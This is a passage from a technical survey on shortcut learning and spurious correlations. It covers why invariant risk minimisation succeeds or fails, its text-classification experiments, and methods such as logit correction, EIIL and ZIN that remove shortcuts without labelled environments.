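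The first of the two conditions is that the environments disturb the effects of Y enough to make every set that contains one unstable. If two hospitals insert chest drains at the same rates and have equally many cases of the disease, a drain predicts the disease equally well in both. A set S that includes the drain then passes the test, and the mistake will show up at a third hospital with different habits. The second condition is that the environments also disturb the causes of Y, so that leaving one out makes the set unstable. Even when the causes do vary, a set that omits some of them can look stable. If one cause has already pushed Y close to its maximum, for example, changes in the others have almost no effect on Y.

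Patel tested the result on simulated data with eight variables, three of them causes. The test accepted sets made up of the causes and one harmless extra variable 92% to 100% of the time, as the theory predicts. Finding the smallest stable set was harder, because it requires many correct decisions at once. The test accepted the causes and rejected every smaller set in three of eight simulations with 500 examples, and in seven of eight with 2,000.

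The tests can also reject the true causes more often than they should. On linear data, two natural designs rejected them in 49% and 100% of runs, although their nominal error rate was 5%. Environments that differ strongly are the most informative, but their inputs also fall in different ranges, which can cause a test to falsely detect a change in how the inputs relate to Y.

In *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026) aim to exclude variables affected by the outcome Y, even stable ones, such as a downstream biological measurement. Their model treats each variable either as a cause of Y, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or as an effect of Y, with a separate coefficient for each environment. Irrelevant variables can still be classed as causes, so a second selection step removes them.

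That is sensible for a scientist looking for causes, but wrong for the small example. The example is anti-causal, so C is an effect of Y and the input contains no causes of Y. The smallest stable set is empty, and invariant causal prediction would select no features. IRM keeps C because it selects the stable representation with the lowest loss, not the smallest one. C is stable only because the two hospitals happen to share both P(C | Y) and the frequency of each label. In Patel's terms, IRM finds C because the first condition fails.

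Even with suitable environments, a few may not be enough. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that stability in the training environments extends to all permitted environments if the training environments are sufficiently varied and number more than

d − r + d/r,

where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent dimensions in the representation. With 100 inputs and 50 dimensions, this means more than 52 environments. They call the result pessimistic, because two or three were enough in their experiments, and they have no equivalent theorem for neural networks. Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, now describes the problem as underspecified in two ways, since training data cover only some of the environments and contain only finitely many examples from each.

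Randomly splitting one dataset produces environments with the same distribution, so comparing them cannot show which features are stable. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the analyst splits the data by a variable that Y does not affect, such as something recorded before the outcome. Splitting by an effect of Y can make even the true causes of Y look unstable.

### When label frequencies differ between environments

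In anti-causal data, the content itself can look unstable. Suppose half of the patients in the first hospital have the disease (Y=1), compared with 80% in the second. C is still right for 75% of sick patients and 75% of healthy ones in both. By Bayes' rule, P(Y=1 | C=1) is

first hospital: (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75

second hospital: (0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.92.

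When C=0, the probability of disease is 25% in the first hospital and 57% in the second, so the best classifier for the second hospital predicts disease for everyone. C therefore violates IRM's constraint, even though the disease produces C in the same way in both hospitals. A classifier that ignores its input also violates the constraint, because the overall frequency of disease is 50% in the first hospital and 80% in the second.

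Grunenwald and colleagues avoided label shift in their anti-causal experiments by keeping label frequencies equal across environments, so IRM's success in those experiments is not evidence that it can handle label shift.

IRMv1 does not behave quite like IRM here. Its penalty only measures whether multiplying the logits would reduce the loss, and the C predictor with logits of ±ln 3 still has a derivative of zero in both hospitals. In the second hospital, this predictor needs a constant added to its logits, which the penalty does not measure. However, ordinary training on the pooled data, where 65% of patients are sick, would add such a constant to both logits. The derivatives would then be +0.052 and −0.052, so the penalty discourages a predictor that uses only C and is calibrated for the pooled data.

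One remedy is to compare the environments separately within each label. Among patients with the disease, C=1 in 75% of cases at both hospitals, so C passes this test. The test is the earlier conditional independence condition with the environment in place of S. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that matching distributions within each label could work as well as IRM on the coloured digits, but would fail if the mix of digits varied between environments. Another remedy is to weight the patients in each hospital so that both labels are equally common, which brings the 92% back to 75%. Both remedies rely on P(C | Y) being stable.

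Hidden causes of the label create a similar problem in the causal direction. In the earlier product-review example, a review that mentions a rival product has a 90% chance of a helpful vote if it is about a book and a 50% chance if it is about clothes. If half of the reviews on a site are about books, 70% of the reviews that mention a rival are helpful. If 80% are about books, 82% of them are. Mentioning a rival is a genuine cause of helpfulness, but its relationship to the label appears unstable when the product type is unobserved. Balancing the labels on each site would only narrow the difference to 70% versus 74%.

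## When does invariant risk minimisation succeed, and when does it fail?

Two hospitals were enough for IRM in the small example because there was only one shortcut. With several shortcuts, some combination of them can look stable at both hospitals even though each shortcut changes.

### More shortcuts than hospitals

Suppose scanners at two hospitals leave two marks, A and B, on each X-ray. Let y = 1 for disease and y = −1 for health, and let every feature have independent noise with variance 1. The content averages 0.67y at both hospitals, so it gives the right diagnosis 75% of the time. Mark A averages y at the first hospital and 0.5y at the second, while mark B averages 0.5y at the first and y at the second.

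Neither mark satisfies IRM's constraint on its own, but their sum averages 1.5y at both hospitals, so the best classifier gives the sum the same weight at both. A linear version of IRM therefore keeps the sum along with the content, because using both gives a lower loss than using the content alone.

| Features used | Accuracy at both training hospitals | Accuracy if both marks reverse |
|---|---|---|
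| Content | 75% | 75% |
| A + B | 86% | 14% |
| Content and A + B | 90% | 30% |

A third training hospital where both marks average 0.5y would expose the problem, because the sum would average y there instead of 1.5y.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general rule for models of this kind. They assume unlimited training data and an input that is a linear mixture of content and spurious features. The label frequencies and the content's distribution given the label are the same in every environment, but the spurious features have a different average in each. If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, any useful linear representation that satisfies the constraint contains only content, apart from degenerate cases. If there are at least as many spurious dimensions as environments, and the environments' averages are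 linearly independent, the best solution to IRM's problem uses spurious features. A predictor that uses no content can also satisfy the constraint and outperform one that uses only content, as A + B does here.

With 100 inputs, half of them spurious, the rule requires 51 environments. The earlier bound from Arjovsky and colleagues requires 53, but it did not establish what happens with fewer. The rule also helps explain why two environments were enough for the coloured digits, where colour was the only shortcut. The background of a photograph can vary in so many ways that nobody has enough environments to satisfy the rule.

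### Inputs unlike any in training

Rosenfeld and colleagues' second result shows that, for non-linear representations, the number of environments alone does not guarantee that IRM succeeds. They construct a predictor that uses only the content on inputs similar to the training data and behaves like the ERM predictor on all other inputs.

When the spurious features have many dimensions, nearly all their values from one environment lie within a certain distance of the average for their label. With 100 spurious dimensions of variance 1, for example, at most about four training inputs in a million lie more than 14.1 from the relevant average. Using the shortcut only beyond that distance slightly lowers a predictor's training loss and has almost no effect on its IRMv1 penalty. At a new hospital whose averages are far from all the training averages, the predictor uses the shortcut on almost every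 input. If the shortcut also favours the wrong label strongly enough there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

This failure requires unfamiliar inputs, so reversing a correlation is not enough to cause it. If a new hospital has exactly the same marks as a training hospital but with the labels swapped, its inputs look familiar, and the predictor uses the content. In the dialogue that ends their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues had already acknowledged that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work on unfamiliar inputs.

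Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorise them. The theorem also proves only that such a predictor exists, and training might never find it. But neither IRM's penalty nor those in REx and several similar methods protect against such a predictor.

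### A penalty that accepts the wrong predictor

Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 can fail even when there is only one shortcut and the inputs are familiar. This happens because a zero penalty only means that rescaling all the outputs would not reduce the loss.

In their example, C agrees with Y 90% of the time, and S agrees with Y 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. All three variables are coded as +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. Let a be the predictor's output when C = S = 1 and b its output when C = 1 and S = −1, with the signs reversed when C = −1. The penalty is zero in both environments if

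0.9a² + 0.1b² = 0.9a − 0.1b

0.8(a² − b²) = a − b.

The second equation holds if a = b, which gives the predictor that uses C alone, with outputs of ±0.8. It also holds if a + b = 1.25, and then a = 0.96 and b = 0.29 satisfy the first equation. This second predictor is too confident when C and S agree and not confident enough when they disagree. The two errors cancel when all outputs are scaled together, so the penalty is zero.

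| Predictor | Loss, S right 80% | Loss, S right 75% | Loss, S right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| C alone (exact IRM) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 selects the second predictor because it has a lower training loss than the predictor that uses C alone. The selected predictor relies on S more than ERM does, and increasing λ increases that reliance. Adding more environments does not help as long as S is right more than 72% of the time in each, because a predictor with zero penalty in two of these environments has zero penalty in all of them.

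In this example, the failure harms only the predictors' confidence. All three follow C whenever C and S disagree, so all are 90% accurate in every environment. With squared error, the failure occurs only when C is right more than about 85% of the time, so it does not affect the small example, where C is right 75% of the time. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with the logarithmic loss when C was right 95% of the time.

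They then trained neural networks on coloured digits with the same probabilities. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same loss after the reversal, so IRMv1 lost its advantage but did not do worse than ERM, as the calculation predicts for an ideal learner. On the original coloured digits, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. However, the IRMv1 network with the best training objective did worse in the test than always answering zero.

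Sampling noise is also a problem, because a feature that is equally reliable everywhere will appear slightly more or less reliable in each finite dataset. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by changing the reliability of C from 75% in all three environments to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, with similar small changes to S. No useful predictor then satisfied the constraint exactly. As λ increased, IRMv1 at first behaved as it had without the noise, then abruptly switched to predicting zero for every input. The analyst therefore has to choose a λ large enough to remove the shortcut but small enough to tolerate noise in the content.

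Even exact IRM can choose the wrong stable feature if there are several. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each have a fixed relationship to the label, but the second is blank more often in some environments than in others. If the second feature is rarely blank in the training environments, IRM selects it over the first. The resulting predictor is hardly better than a constant in environments where that feature is almost always blank.

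### How different the environments must be

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much the shortcuts vary between environments with a quantity called γ. For each value c of the content and each spurious feature Sⱼ, they calculate the gap

Δⱼ(c) = max_e E_e[Sⱼ | C=c] − min_e E_e[Sⱼ | C=c],

which is the difference between the feature's highest and lowest average in any environment. Then

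γ = √( E[ maxⱼ Δⱼ(C)² ] ).

In the small example, with S coded as +1 or −1, the average of S when C=1 is 0.4 at the first hospital and 0.3 at the second. The gap is also 0.1 for the other value of C, so γ is 0.1. If S were right 85.5% of the time at one hospital and 84.5% at the other, γ would be 0.01.

Zhou and colleagues study a model in which the features are normally distributed and the label shifts the spurious ones by a different amount in each environment. If these shifts are the same everywhere, γ is zero and the content cannot be identified from any amount of data. Otherwise, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

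k(d − k) / (mγ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of content dimensions and m the number of environments. With substantially fewer examples, no method can reliably find the content. The square appears because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap one tenth as large takes 100 times as many. The λ that IRMv1 needed in the small example grew by the same factor.

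A large γ is not sufficient, because γ measures only the feature that varies most. In the example with two scanner marks, γ is well above zero, but the sum of the marks does not vary. The formula therefore also requires variation in every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of content features that Zhou and colleagues' method identified from 20% to 100%. Random guessing would also find 20% under their standard settings, where 4 of the 20 features are content features. The results on real images are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86% between the settings they call low and high diversity, but ERM's rose even more, from 68% to 84%. The high-diversity setting had removed the shared correlation between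 bird and background, which helps any method. On coloured digits, IRM beat ERM by seven percentage points in the worst group even with γ set to zero, when the environments contain no information IRM can use, so something other than detecting unstable features must explain the difference.

### Enough data, but too much computation

Zhou and colleagues also argue that finding the content can take an impractical amount of computation even with enough data. They start from a sparse recovery problem, in which a label depends on a combination of a few of many inputs. They assume that trying every combination would solve this problem with a moderate number of examples, but that no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

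Adding one feature whose correlation with the label differs between environments turns the original problem into a shortcut problem. The content is then the hidden combination, so a fast algorithm that found it would also solve the original problem. The argument needs only two environments.

The assumption is unproved. It is motivated by the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network and is widely believed to be hard. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows from that problem's hardness. The difficulty also has little to do with the shortcut, because the added feature is a single input, and the task would be exactly as hard if someone pointed it out and deleted it. The result therefore describes cases where the content itself is hard to find, and it applies to the worst case. Zhou and colleagues list several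 conditions under which fast methods work, for example when the shortcuts' correlations with the label visibly change between environments but the content's do not.

### Nine tests on text

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRMv1 under conditions close to the theory's favourable case, with one designated shortcut whose strength differed between two environments. Two of their three datasets had causal tasks. In one, the classifier predicted whether readers found a book review helpful, and in the other, which of four topics a news article covered. The third dataset had an anti-causal task, predicting whether a plot description came from a thriller or a romance.

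For each dataset they created three kinds of shortcut:

- Caused by the label. They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words throughout the text. It matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and never in the test.
- Confounding. A hidden variable influenced the training labels, and the inserted word indicated its value with an error rate of 1% or 10%. In the test the word always indicated the wrong value.
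- Selection. They chose texts so that an existing feature matched the label 70% or 90% of the time, and never in the test. The feature was the star rating for book reviews and the length of the text for the other two datasets.

All classifiers used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers. Grunenwald and colleagues kept DistilBERT frozen and trained only a linear classifier on its output, so ERM and IRMv1 differed only in their objective. The table shows accuracy in the reversed test, with ERM first and IRMv1 second.

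| Shortcut | Book reviews | News | Plot descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRMv1 did better in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM because it gave up a useful feature.

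These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 by comparing accuracy on reversed data, which would not be available in practice. The results for confounding are also less reliable than they look in the table. In the experiments used to choose λ, ERM beat IRMv1 on all three datasets with this kind of shortcut, for every λ and every level of label noise, although the paper states that IRM was consistently better.

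Label noise explains part of the advantage. For the shortcuts caused by the label, Grunenwald and colleagues made 20% of the training labels wrong so that the content would not be much more reliable than the inserted word. When they raised the noise on book reviews from none to 25%, ERM's accuracy after the reversal fell from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRMv1's stayed at about 67%. But on the news articles without label noise, ERM reached 80.7% and IRMv1 with the same λ only 73.3%. If the content is reliable enough, ERM may not rely much on the shortcut, and the penalty can then lower accuracy.

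### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also used Bias in Bios, a collection of 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. Each task was to distinguish a profession with mostly men from one with mostly women. In training, 99% of the people in one environment and 80% in the other had the typical gender for their profession, while in the test nobody did. They again added label noise, this time 25%, and increased λ to 1,000.

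Across ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRMv1. The gain was largest for professions with similar biographies, where gender was most useful in training. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five most similar pairs, and from 58.4% to 85.3% for five pairs of very different professions. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

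In the last experiment, the shortcut was an actor's name in a film review. The experimenters replaced names in 5% of the training reviews, using Morgan Freeman for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones. The names followed this pattern all of the time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. For the test, they compared original reviews with versions that contained a matching or misleading name.

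| Method | Original review | Matching name | Misleading name | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% | 73.9% |
| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% | 70.4% |

With λ = 10, accuracy on the combined test was 74.5%, slightly better than ERM, but the names still had most of their effect. The stronger penalty reduced that effect but also made the classifier worse on reviews without an inserted name. These names already have associations in the pretrained model, so a linear classifier may not be able to discard them without losing some information about sentiment.

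The stronger penalty did not make the classifier ignore the names either. Putting Freeman's name into negative reviews still lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, but putting Sandler's into positive reviews raised it by 5.1 points, so the classifier had started to treat his name as a positive sign. Because these effects partly cancel, the average loss of 4.9 points makes the classifier look more invariant than it was.

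### Smaller gains on language inference

In an earlier study, *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov found much less benefit from IRMv1 on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In a toy version with single letters, however, the results matched the theory perfectly. When the shortcut reversed, ERM was 0% accurate and IRMv1 was 100% accurate.

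They then added artificial marker words to SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, and trained all of BERT instead of only a final classifier. The markers matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the markers were always wrong, ERM was 79.2% accurate and IRMv1 83.5%, compared with 88.9% for a model trained without markers. The sentences were a better guide to the label than the markers, so relying on the markers did little to lower ERM's training loss.

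Dranker and colleagues tested two natural shortcuts: words in the second sentence that give away the label, and word overlap between the two sentences. They trained a separate model using only the shortcut, sorted the examples by whether its confident predictions were right, and mixed them to create environments with shortcut strengths of 70% and 90%. Compared with ERM, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1% on examples where the second sentence was misleading, but lowered it from 97.4% to 91.4% on examples where it was helpful. For word overlap, the score on misleading examples rose from 62.7 to 64.1, less than the variation between training runs. The misleading examples may also have been inherently harder, since human annotators disagreed about them more often.

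IRMv1's advantage tended to disappear when the shortcut was weaker or appeared in fewer examples, or when there was less training data. In some runs on smaller datasets, accuracy fell to near chance even on the training data, much like the switch to a constant predictor in Kamath and colleagues' example. On two separate test sets designed to expose shortcuts, IRMv1 did no better than ERM.

### Environments built to expose the shortcut

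Grunenwald and colleagues attribute the limited benefit in the earlier study to its use of text genres as environments. But Dranker and colleagues built their environments to differ in the strength of a known shortcut, and their main experiments on real sentence pairs used the same strengths, 70% and 90%, as many of the later tests. Building suitable environments therefore cannot explain the difference between the studies. Two more likely explanations are the reliability of the content and the choice between training a whole language model and training only a linear classifier, but no experiment separates them.

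IRM still seems to need suitable environments to achieve the large gains. In the confounding tests, Grunenwald and colleagues changed only how well the inserted word tracked the hidden variable. They report that IRM fails if the hidden variable's influence on the label changes instead. They also note that the best predictor can become unstable if the hidden variable's values become more or less common, as in the earlier example of books and clothes. Real hospitals or websites can differ in all three ways at once.

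Building the environments also required information about the shortcut, which IRM is supposed to do without. The experimenters knew each inserted word, each person's gender and each text's length, and Dranker and colleagues needed a model of the shortcut to sort their examples. An analyst with the same information could often use reweighting or logit adjustment instead, because the pooled training data always contained some examples where the shortcut was wrong. Neither study compares IRMv1 with those methods, so the results do not show whether an analyst who has shortcut labels should prefer IRMv1.

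## What can be done when nobody has labelled the shortcut?

Without shortcut labels or recorded environments, the inputs and labels alone do not determine which feature is the shortcut. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with the same numbers as the earlier IRM example, where S was right 90% of the time at one hospital and 80% at the other, and C was right 75% of the time at both. If an analyst pools the records without the hospital names, S is right 85% of the time and C 75%. But the pooled table would be the same if S were right 85% of the time at both hospitals and C were right 80% of the time at one and 70% at the other. In that case, S would be the stable feature and C the shortcut.

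IRM can find the stable feature in either case if it is given the hospital names. A method that lacks the names returns the same classifier in both cases, so it must fail in one of them. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that data pooled from several environments could always have come from a different process with different stable features. Methods that work without shortcut labels therefore need an extra assumption or another source of information.

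### A biased network in place of the labels

The most common assumption is that an ordinary network relies mainly on the shortcut, so its predictions can replace the missing values of S. Logit correction, Liu and colleagues' version of logit adjustment, uses this idea to train two networks together. The first is deliberately biased, and its outputs give an estimate of P(y, s). The second trains with the corrected loss described earlier and makes the final predictions.

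The biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy,

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1, usually 0.7 in their experiments. Compared with the logarithmic loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by p^q. With q = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.93 for an example whose correct label gets a probability of 90%, but only 0.20 for one whose correct label gets 10%. The network therefore concentrates on examples it already classifies well. If the assumption holds, these are the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label.

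The small example shows why the generalised loss helps. Liu and colleagues treat the biased network's output as an estimate of P(s | x) and average it over the examples with each label. With the ordinary loss, an ideal network would give estimated odds of 5.2 to 1 that S matches the label, instead of the true 9 to 1, because its probabilities also reflect C. The generalised loss pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which raises the estimate to 8.6 to 1. Subtracting ln 8.6 then leaves odds for Y=1 of 3.1 when C=1 and S=1, and 0.35 when C=0 and S=1, close to the 3 and 1/3 that true shortcut labels would give.

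The biased network predicts labels, so the analyst also has to know which shortcut value goes with which label. This is simple if each digit has its own usual colour. If two digits share a colour, the analyst adds their probabilities, and if one digit has two usual colours, a clustering step has to separate them. A wrong guess may not matter much. When Liu and colleagues assumed one colour per digit in data where this was false, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

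They tested the method on coloured digits and on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which each class usually has its own kind of visual distortion. The table shows accuracy on balanced test data for different proportions of training examples that conflict with the shortcut. DFA (disentangled feature augmentation) reweights examples and swaps features between them. Of the methods in the table, only Group DRO used true shortcut labels in training.

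| Method | Digits, 0.5% conflicting | Digits, 5% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% conflicting | CIFAR-10, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.19% | 82.17% | 23.08% | 39.42% |
| DFA | 65.22% | 89.66% | 29.95% | 51.13% |
| Logit correction | 71.25% | 91.16% | 34.56% | 54.55% |
| Group DRO | 63.12% | 84.20% | 33.44% | 57.32% |

With 0.5% conflicting examples, logit correction beat DFA by 6.03 percentage points on the digits and 4.61 on the photographs. Some of the improvement comes from a second technique, which blends each conflicting image with another image of the same label in which the shortcut agrees with the label. In a test on face photographs, with age as the label and gender as the shortcut, accuracy on conflicting examples was 56.87% for ERM, 63.22% with blending alone, 66.51% with the correction alone and 69.67% with both.

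### Choosing a model without shortcut labels

Logit correction does not need shortcut labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them on validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop. In figures collected by Tsirigotis and colleagues, selecting the model with shortcut labels raises ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.7%. On photographs of celebrities, where the label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender, it raises the accuracy from 47.2% to 77.8%.

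Tsirigotis and colleagues avoid shortcut labels in both steps with unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA). They first train a network on images without labels (self-supervised learning), for example by having it match two altered copies of the same picture. They then freeze this network, train a linear classifier on its output to predict the label, and use the classifier's predictions in place of S. They compute the correction from how often each prediction occurs with each true label, and use it to fine-tune a second copy of the pretrained network.

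The same predictions can also be used to choose a model. Tsirigotis and colleagues divide the validation data by true label and stand-in prediction, compute the accuracy in each part, and select the model with the highest average or minimum accuracy. This would not work if the biased network fitted its data perfectly, because its predictions would equal the labels and the criterion would reduce to ordinary accuracy. A linear classifier on a frozen network is less likely to fit the data perfectly. In a search over settings on Corrupted CIFAR-10, the criterion's correlation with balanced test accuracy was 0.82 with self-supervised pretraining and 0.69 with a network trained on labels throughout.

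uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on the celebrity photographs. Logit correction, which used validation labels, reached 90.5% and 88.1%. On the celebrity photographs and Corrupted CIFAR-10, replacing the stand-in with the true shortcut labels changed uLA's results only slightly. It made a large difference in the earlier test with missing combinations of shape and colour, so the stand-in had evidently not captured colour well there.

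### Splitting the data by a biased network's errors

A biased network can also provide the environments that IRM needs. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) trains a network with ERM and looks for the split of the training data into two parts that maximises IRMv1's penalty for this network. It then trains a new classifier on the two parts with IRM or group DRO.

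If the biased network uses only S, the best split puts the examples where S matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. In the small example, S is then always right in the first environment and always wrong in the second, while C is right 75% of the time in both. IRM sums the environments' average losses without weighting them by size, so the 10% of examples in the second environment count as much as the 90% in the first. As a result, using S doesn't reduce the total loss, even without a penalty.

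Creager and colleagues prove that this split is the most informative one for a network that relies only on the shortcut, but their proof doesn't cover a network that also uses content. Their Waterbirds network used both, and EIIL still raised worst-group accuracy by 18 percentage points over ordinary training.

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two criteria that any such split must meet. No shortcut, or combination of shortcuts, may predict the label in the same way in every part. The ratio between the labels must also be the same in every part.

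The split in the small example meets both criteria, but a second shortcut can violate the first. Suppose another feature, B, also agrees with the label 80% of the time, independently of C and S given Y. If the biased network relies only on S, EIIL splits the data by whether S agrees with the label. B agrees with the label 80% of the time in both parts, so IRM keeps it. The resulting classifier follows B whenever B and C disagree, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 20% if B's correlation with the label reverses. Logit correction with the same biased network would also keep B.

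Chen and colleagues found that EIIL's split of MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, violates the second criterion. One part had 2.87 examples of the first label for each example of the second, and the other had only 0.17. This difference makes the content look unstable, as in the earlier example of two hospitals with different disease rates. Chen and colleagues' own method groups examples by the biased network's prediction, so that within a group the prediction gives no further information about the label. It then weights the examples to make the labels equally common in each group. In the small example, this amounts to ordinary reweighting with the network's predictions in place of S.

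### When the biased network has learned the content

All of these methods can do harm if the network they treat as biased relies on the content. Suppose S agrees with the label only 70% of the time in the small example, while C still agrees 75% of the time. The ERM predictor then follows C whenever the two disagree, so its predictions always match C. Logit correction treats those predictions as the shortcut and subtracts ln 3, which removes C's contribution and leaves only S. The resulting classifier is 70% accurate in training and 30% accurate if S reverses, whereas ERM is 75% accurate in both cases.

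The uLA criterion for choosing a model would not reveal the mistake. When the stand-in is a copy of C, a classifier that follows C is always right in half of the parts and always wrong in the others, so it averages 50%. A classifier that follows S scores 70%, so the criterion would choose it.

Lin and colleagues showed the same failure with images. They made a second version of the coloured digits in which colour was the stable feature and shape was the shortcut. In both versions, the label matched the shape 75% of the time and the colour 85% of the time in the pooled training data. In the test data, the label matched the shortcut only 10% of the time.

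| Method | Test accuracy, colour is the shortcut | Test accuracy, shape is the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL discarded colour in both versions because the ERM network relied on colour in both. EIIL could not have treated the two versions differently, since nothing in the pooled data distinguishes them.

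*Let Samples Speak* (2025) explicitly assumes that a network becomes biased only when the shortcut's features are stronger than the content's. Other methods assume that networks learn shortcuts first. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), for instance, takes its stand-in labels from a network trained for a single pass through the data. Both assumptions are plausible for a colour or a background, but they may fail for a faint hospital token on an X-ray of an obvious disease.

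### Other sources of information

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses an extra variable recorded with each example, such as the date or the place. Using only that variable, it looks for the split of the data on which the classifier's features seem least stable, while the classifier learns features that are stable across the split. If the hospital names are missing but the two hospitals supplied their X-rays in different years, splitting by year would recover the environments. The variable has to track changes in the shortcut, but the relationship between content and label must not vary with it. The year would be a poor choice if doctors had also changed how they diagnosed the disease.

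Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation*, instead use the knowledge that an image's background should not affect its label. A small network corrects the classifier's logits for each training image, using ten measurements such as the image's loss and the frequency of its class. None of these measurements identifies the background. The causal knowledge comes from a small set of additional images, ten per class in one experiment, and edited copies of them. Copies with a new background keep their label, while the classifier should no longer give the original label to copies in which the object has been replaced. Training alternates between the two networks and adjusts the corrections so that the classifier does well on the edited set. A penalty also discourages the classifier from responding to background pixels.

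Adding the edited copies lowered the error rate from 21.9% to 18.0% on the imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 described earlier, and from 54.2% to 51.7% on CIFAR-100. These are overall error rates, so part of the gain may come from more varied images rather than less reliance on the background. The method also has to separate objects from backgrounds, which is easier in a photograph of a dog than in an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner.

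### Finding the shortcut first

Sometimes the records contain many attributes and the analyst does not know which are shortcuts. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, use the example of detecting diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina, with records of the camera, the patient's age and sex, and other illnesses. Kidney disease often accompanies the eye damage but does not directly affect the photograph, so it needs no correction. The camera needs correcting for if it is correlated with the diagnosis, because it also affects the photograph.

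One method selects the relevant attributes with two tests. The first discards an attribute if it is independent of the label given all the other attributes. The second keeps a remaining attribute only if the image carries information about it even when the label and the other attributes are known. Independence tests work poorly on whole images, so the second test uses the outputs of a network trained to predict the attributes. The method then reweights the data so that the label is independent of the selected attributes.

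This reduces the need for overlap. If the label is binary and only one of five binary attributes passes both tests, the training data need to cover four groups instead of 64. The method assumes an anti-causal graph in which the relevant attributes are correlated with the label but do not influence it. The tests cannot check this assumption or find a shortcut that nobody recorded.

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, avoid a strict division into shortcuts and content. Their method, AutoACER, estimates how much changing each attribute would change the label. It then penalises the classifier if changing the attribute shifts its prediction by a different amount:

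[ (f(x) − f(x′)) − effect ]²,

where x′ is the input with the attribute changed. An attribute with no effect on the label should therefore have no effect on the prediction, while one with a moderate effect may keep some influence. In a simple linear setting, Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimates only have to rank the attributes correctly.

Calculating the effects requires further assumptions. Kumar and colleagues show that they can be calculated if the label depends only on the observed input and altered inputs are available, as when annotators label texts that a program can edit. They can also be calculated if every attribute that influences the label is recorded, but not in general if some are missing. The method also assumes that content causes the label. In the small example, C is an effect of Y, so changing C would not change Y. If C were one of the recorded attributes, AutoACER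 would penalise the classifier for using it, as if it were a shortcut.

For text, a language model can propose candidate shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give a language model unlabelled training examples and ask it for surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. They keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. To test whether a trained classifier uses a pattern, they have a language model rewrite texts to remove it while preserving the meaning, then measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

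On MNLI, they found ten patterns, including negation and word overlap between the two sentences. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, on six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It raised the odds of its label tenfold, but neither model relied on it.

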